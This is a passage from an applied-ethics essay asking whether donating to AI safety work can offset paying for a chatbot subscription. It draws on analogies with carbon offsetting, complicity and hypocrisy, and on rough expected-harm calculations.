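These demands seem modest. In a discussion on *Jacob Watts's Quick takes*, a commenter thought donating $10 a year to AI safety would more than offset a $20 monthly subscription. The commenter's method assumes that a one per cent rise in safety spending cancels a one per cent rise in spending on more capable AI. With the figures used here, it gives an even smaller donation of $4.80 a year.

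Michael Dickens made a more detailed estimate in *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?* (2025). He assumed that a dollar of revenue raises a company's value by about seven dollars, and that the company raises between 5% and 20% of its value from investors and spends it. He then guessed how much safety work would cancel the harm from all AI companies' spending, though he admits he has no idea what the total cost would be. His median answer was a donation of 6 cents per subscription dollar, but the mean was 87 cents because of a small chance that the harm is very expensive to undo. He decided to donate a dollar for every dollar he pays for Claude.

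The donation's effect is at least as uncertain as the fee's. Nobody has measured the safety elasticity, and it could even be negative for some work, since Bengio thinks research inside the companies sometimes helps them ship the next model. Substitution is a problem here too. If Coefficient Giving would have funded the teacher's charity anyway, her $20 just lets it put $20 toward the next project on its list. One forum commenter doubted for this reason that small donations do enough good, and added that safety projects lack people more than money. In 2023, a GovAI representative said that money was limiting what it could do. But by July 2026, PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, was asking how much of a coming surge in donations the field could use well.

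On the expected-value account, uncertainty alone doesn't rule out offsetting, but the teacher must treat both payments the same way. She can't ignore her fee because its effect is tiny and speculative, then take credit for an equally speculative donation.

### Whose risk rises, and whose falls

If the danger is human extinction, the teacher's fee raises everyone's chance of dying and her donation lowers it, so she protects the same people she endangers. AI fits this condition better than carbon does, because extinction would kill everyone and no one would die in another person's place.

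Donating to offset the risk works less well for smaller catastrophes. A user's subscription fee might speed up models that help criminals attack hospitals, while her donation pays for research on preventing AI from resisting shutdown. Her donation then reduces a different risk from the one her fee increases.

The timing of a donation also matters. Barry and Cullity accept that carbon offsets often take effect later than the emissions. But if the gas would otherwise stay in the air for 1,000 years, removing it a year late leaves only a thousandth of the harm. They estimate that this reduces the expected harm from a lifetime's emissions from about six months of other people's lives to four hours. Delays may matter more for donations to AI safety. If the teacher pays to train a researcher who starts work in five years, and the dangerous models arrive in three, her donation comes too late.

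The condition about Ned is harder to meet. A campaign for a law to slow developers down works by stopping other people from imposing risks. Arguably, so does research that leads a company to change its next model. On Barry and Cullity's view, the teacher would get no credit for either, though she might get some for funding vaccines or air filters that protect people directly from an AI-designed pathogen. Berkey would let her count the campaign, but only if she spent at least as much as it would cost to undo her own contribution directly. No one sells a way to do that for AI, and Berkey thinks that if extractors didn't exist, paying Ned to stay at home wouldn't justify the boat trip.

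Both views apply only if her fee imposes an excessive risk. Barry and Cullity compare emissions with driving, which we let people do for convenience. They calculate that 50 years of driving in the United States causes an expected loss of about 80 hours of life among pedestrians under 20. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the risk elasticity is 0.0001, and each victim would have lived another 40 years, ten years of subscription fees cause an expected loss of about 130 hours. If we accept the driving, we may have to accept the subscription without any donation when the elasticity is roughly that low. At an elasticity of 0.01, the expected loss is 100 times as high, and the case for offsetting is much stronger.

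### Does giving cancel taking part?

In *Moral Offsetting*, Thomas Foerster distinguishes two ways a good act might offset a bad one. It might make the bad act permissible, or it might only keep the person from ending up morally worse overall. In his example, Jeff eats meat and gives an extra $200 a year to animal charities, and he calculates that this donation will prevent as much harm as his diet causes.

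Whether Jeff's gift makes eating meat permissible depends on the moral theory. If people must choose the best set of acts open to them, he ought to give the $200 and be a vegetarian too. If permissibility depends instead on what he would actually do, and he would stop giving if he stopped eating meat, then eating meat may be permissible. The teacher is in the same position, since she could cancel and still donate. The freelance translator differs because she couldn't afford her donation without the chatbot. John and colleagues doubt that such a case counts as offsetting and think it may just be choosing the lesser evil.

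Foerster is more hopeful that donating can reduce blame, but thinks the motive matters. Jeff deserves little or no credit to offset the blame for his diet if he donates only to keep his own record clean, but he deserves more if he donates because he doesn't want to leave animals worse off.

On the complicity accounts, donating does not seem to reduce a user's participation. An airman who helped bomb Dresden and later sent money to rebuild it still took part in the raid, and Lepora and Goodin's formula for blame subtracts nothing for good deeds elsewhere. Likewise, the teacher's money still reaches the developer even if she also donates to AI safety.

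Whether donating makes up for paying for AI seems to depend on which group we blame. In *Climate harms*, Cullity (2019) argues that the case for a duty to offset emissions is stronger if it starts from the harm emitters do together than from the expected harm of one person's emissions. If offsetting can answer a complaint about what emitters do together, donating might answer a similar complaint about the people who fund the AI race. Someone who does more to restrain the race than to speed it up doesn't fit easily into that group, but she is still one of OpenAI's customers. Her donation makes clear that she doesn't share the company's purpose, but if her complicity was very weak to begin with, a little of it probably remains.

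### Hypocrisy and the cost of giving it up

A campaigner who tells other people to cancel their AI subscriptions while keeping her own can fairly be called a hypocrite. The charge is weaker if she wants a law that would bind everyone, including her. Similarly, someone can campaign for a lower speed limit and drive at the current one until it changes.

Her conduct may still affect whether people listen to her. A 2016 study by Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber showed that people found climate researchers less credible, and were less willing to follow their advice on saving energy, if the researchers used a lot of energy themselves. A campaigner who has given up ChatGPT can say so when a friend asks why she doesn't use it. But another forum commenter noted that effective climate campaigners often fly to meetings, and suggested using chatbots for work but not for entertainment.

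One advantage of abstaining is that it doesn't depend on a charity's success. If the teacher stops paying, she knows that OpenAI no longer gets her $20 a month, whereas if she donates, she can only hope that a researcher uses the money well. Abstaining would also save her $240 a year, which she could donate.

However, the user who matched payments with donations thought it would be bad for the world if people worried about AI stopped using it, because they would fall behind in research and policy. This argument is strong for someone who works on AI safety but weak for the teacher. She also can't avoid funding AI entirely, since many of the firms she buys from pay for it.

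Foerster suggests that people aim for moral efficiency by starting with whatever achieves the most for the least sacrifice, since they will sacrifice only so much for morality. Suppose the subscription is worth $500 a year more to the teacher than it costs. If a dollar of safety work lowers the risk as much as a dollar of revenue raises it, she can offset her effect by donating $240, less than half of what she would lose by giving up the chatbot. If safety work is only a quarter as effective, she would have to donate $960, and cancelling her subscription would be the smaller sacrifice. Foerster suggests only which option to start with, and doesn't claim that choosing it makes the other one optional.

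A subscriber who rarely opens the app might value it at only $20 a year more than it costs. To find donating cheaper than cancelling, she would have to believe that a dollar given to safety work does at least 12 times as much good as a dollar of revenue does harm.
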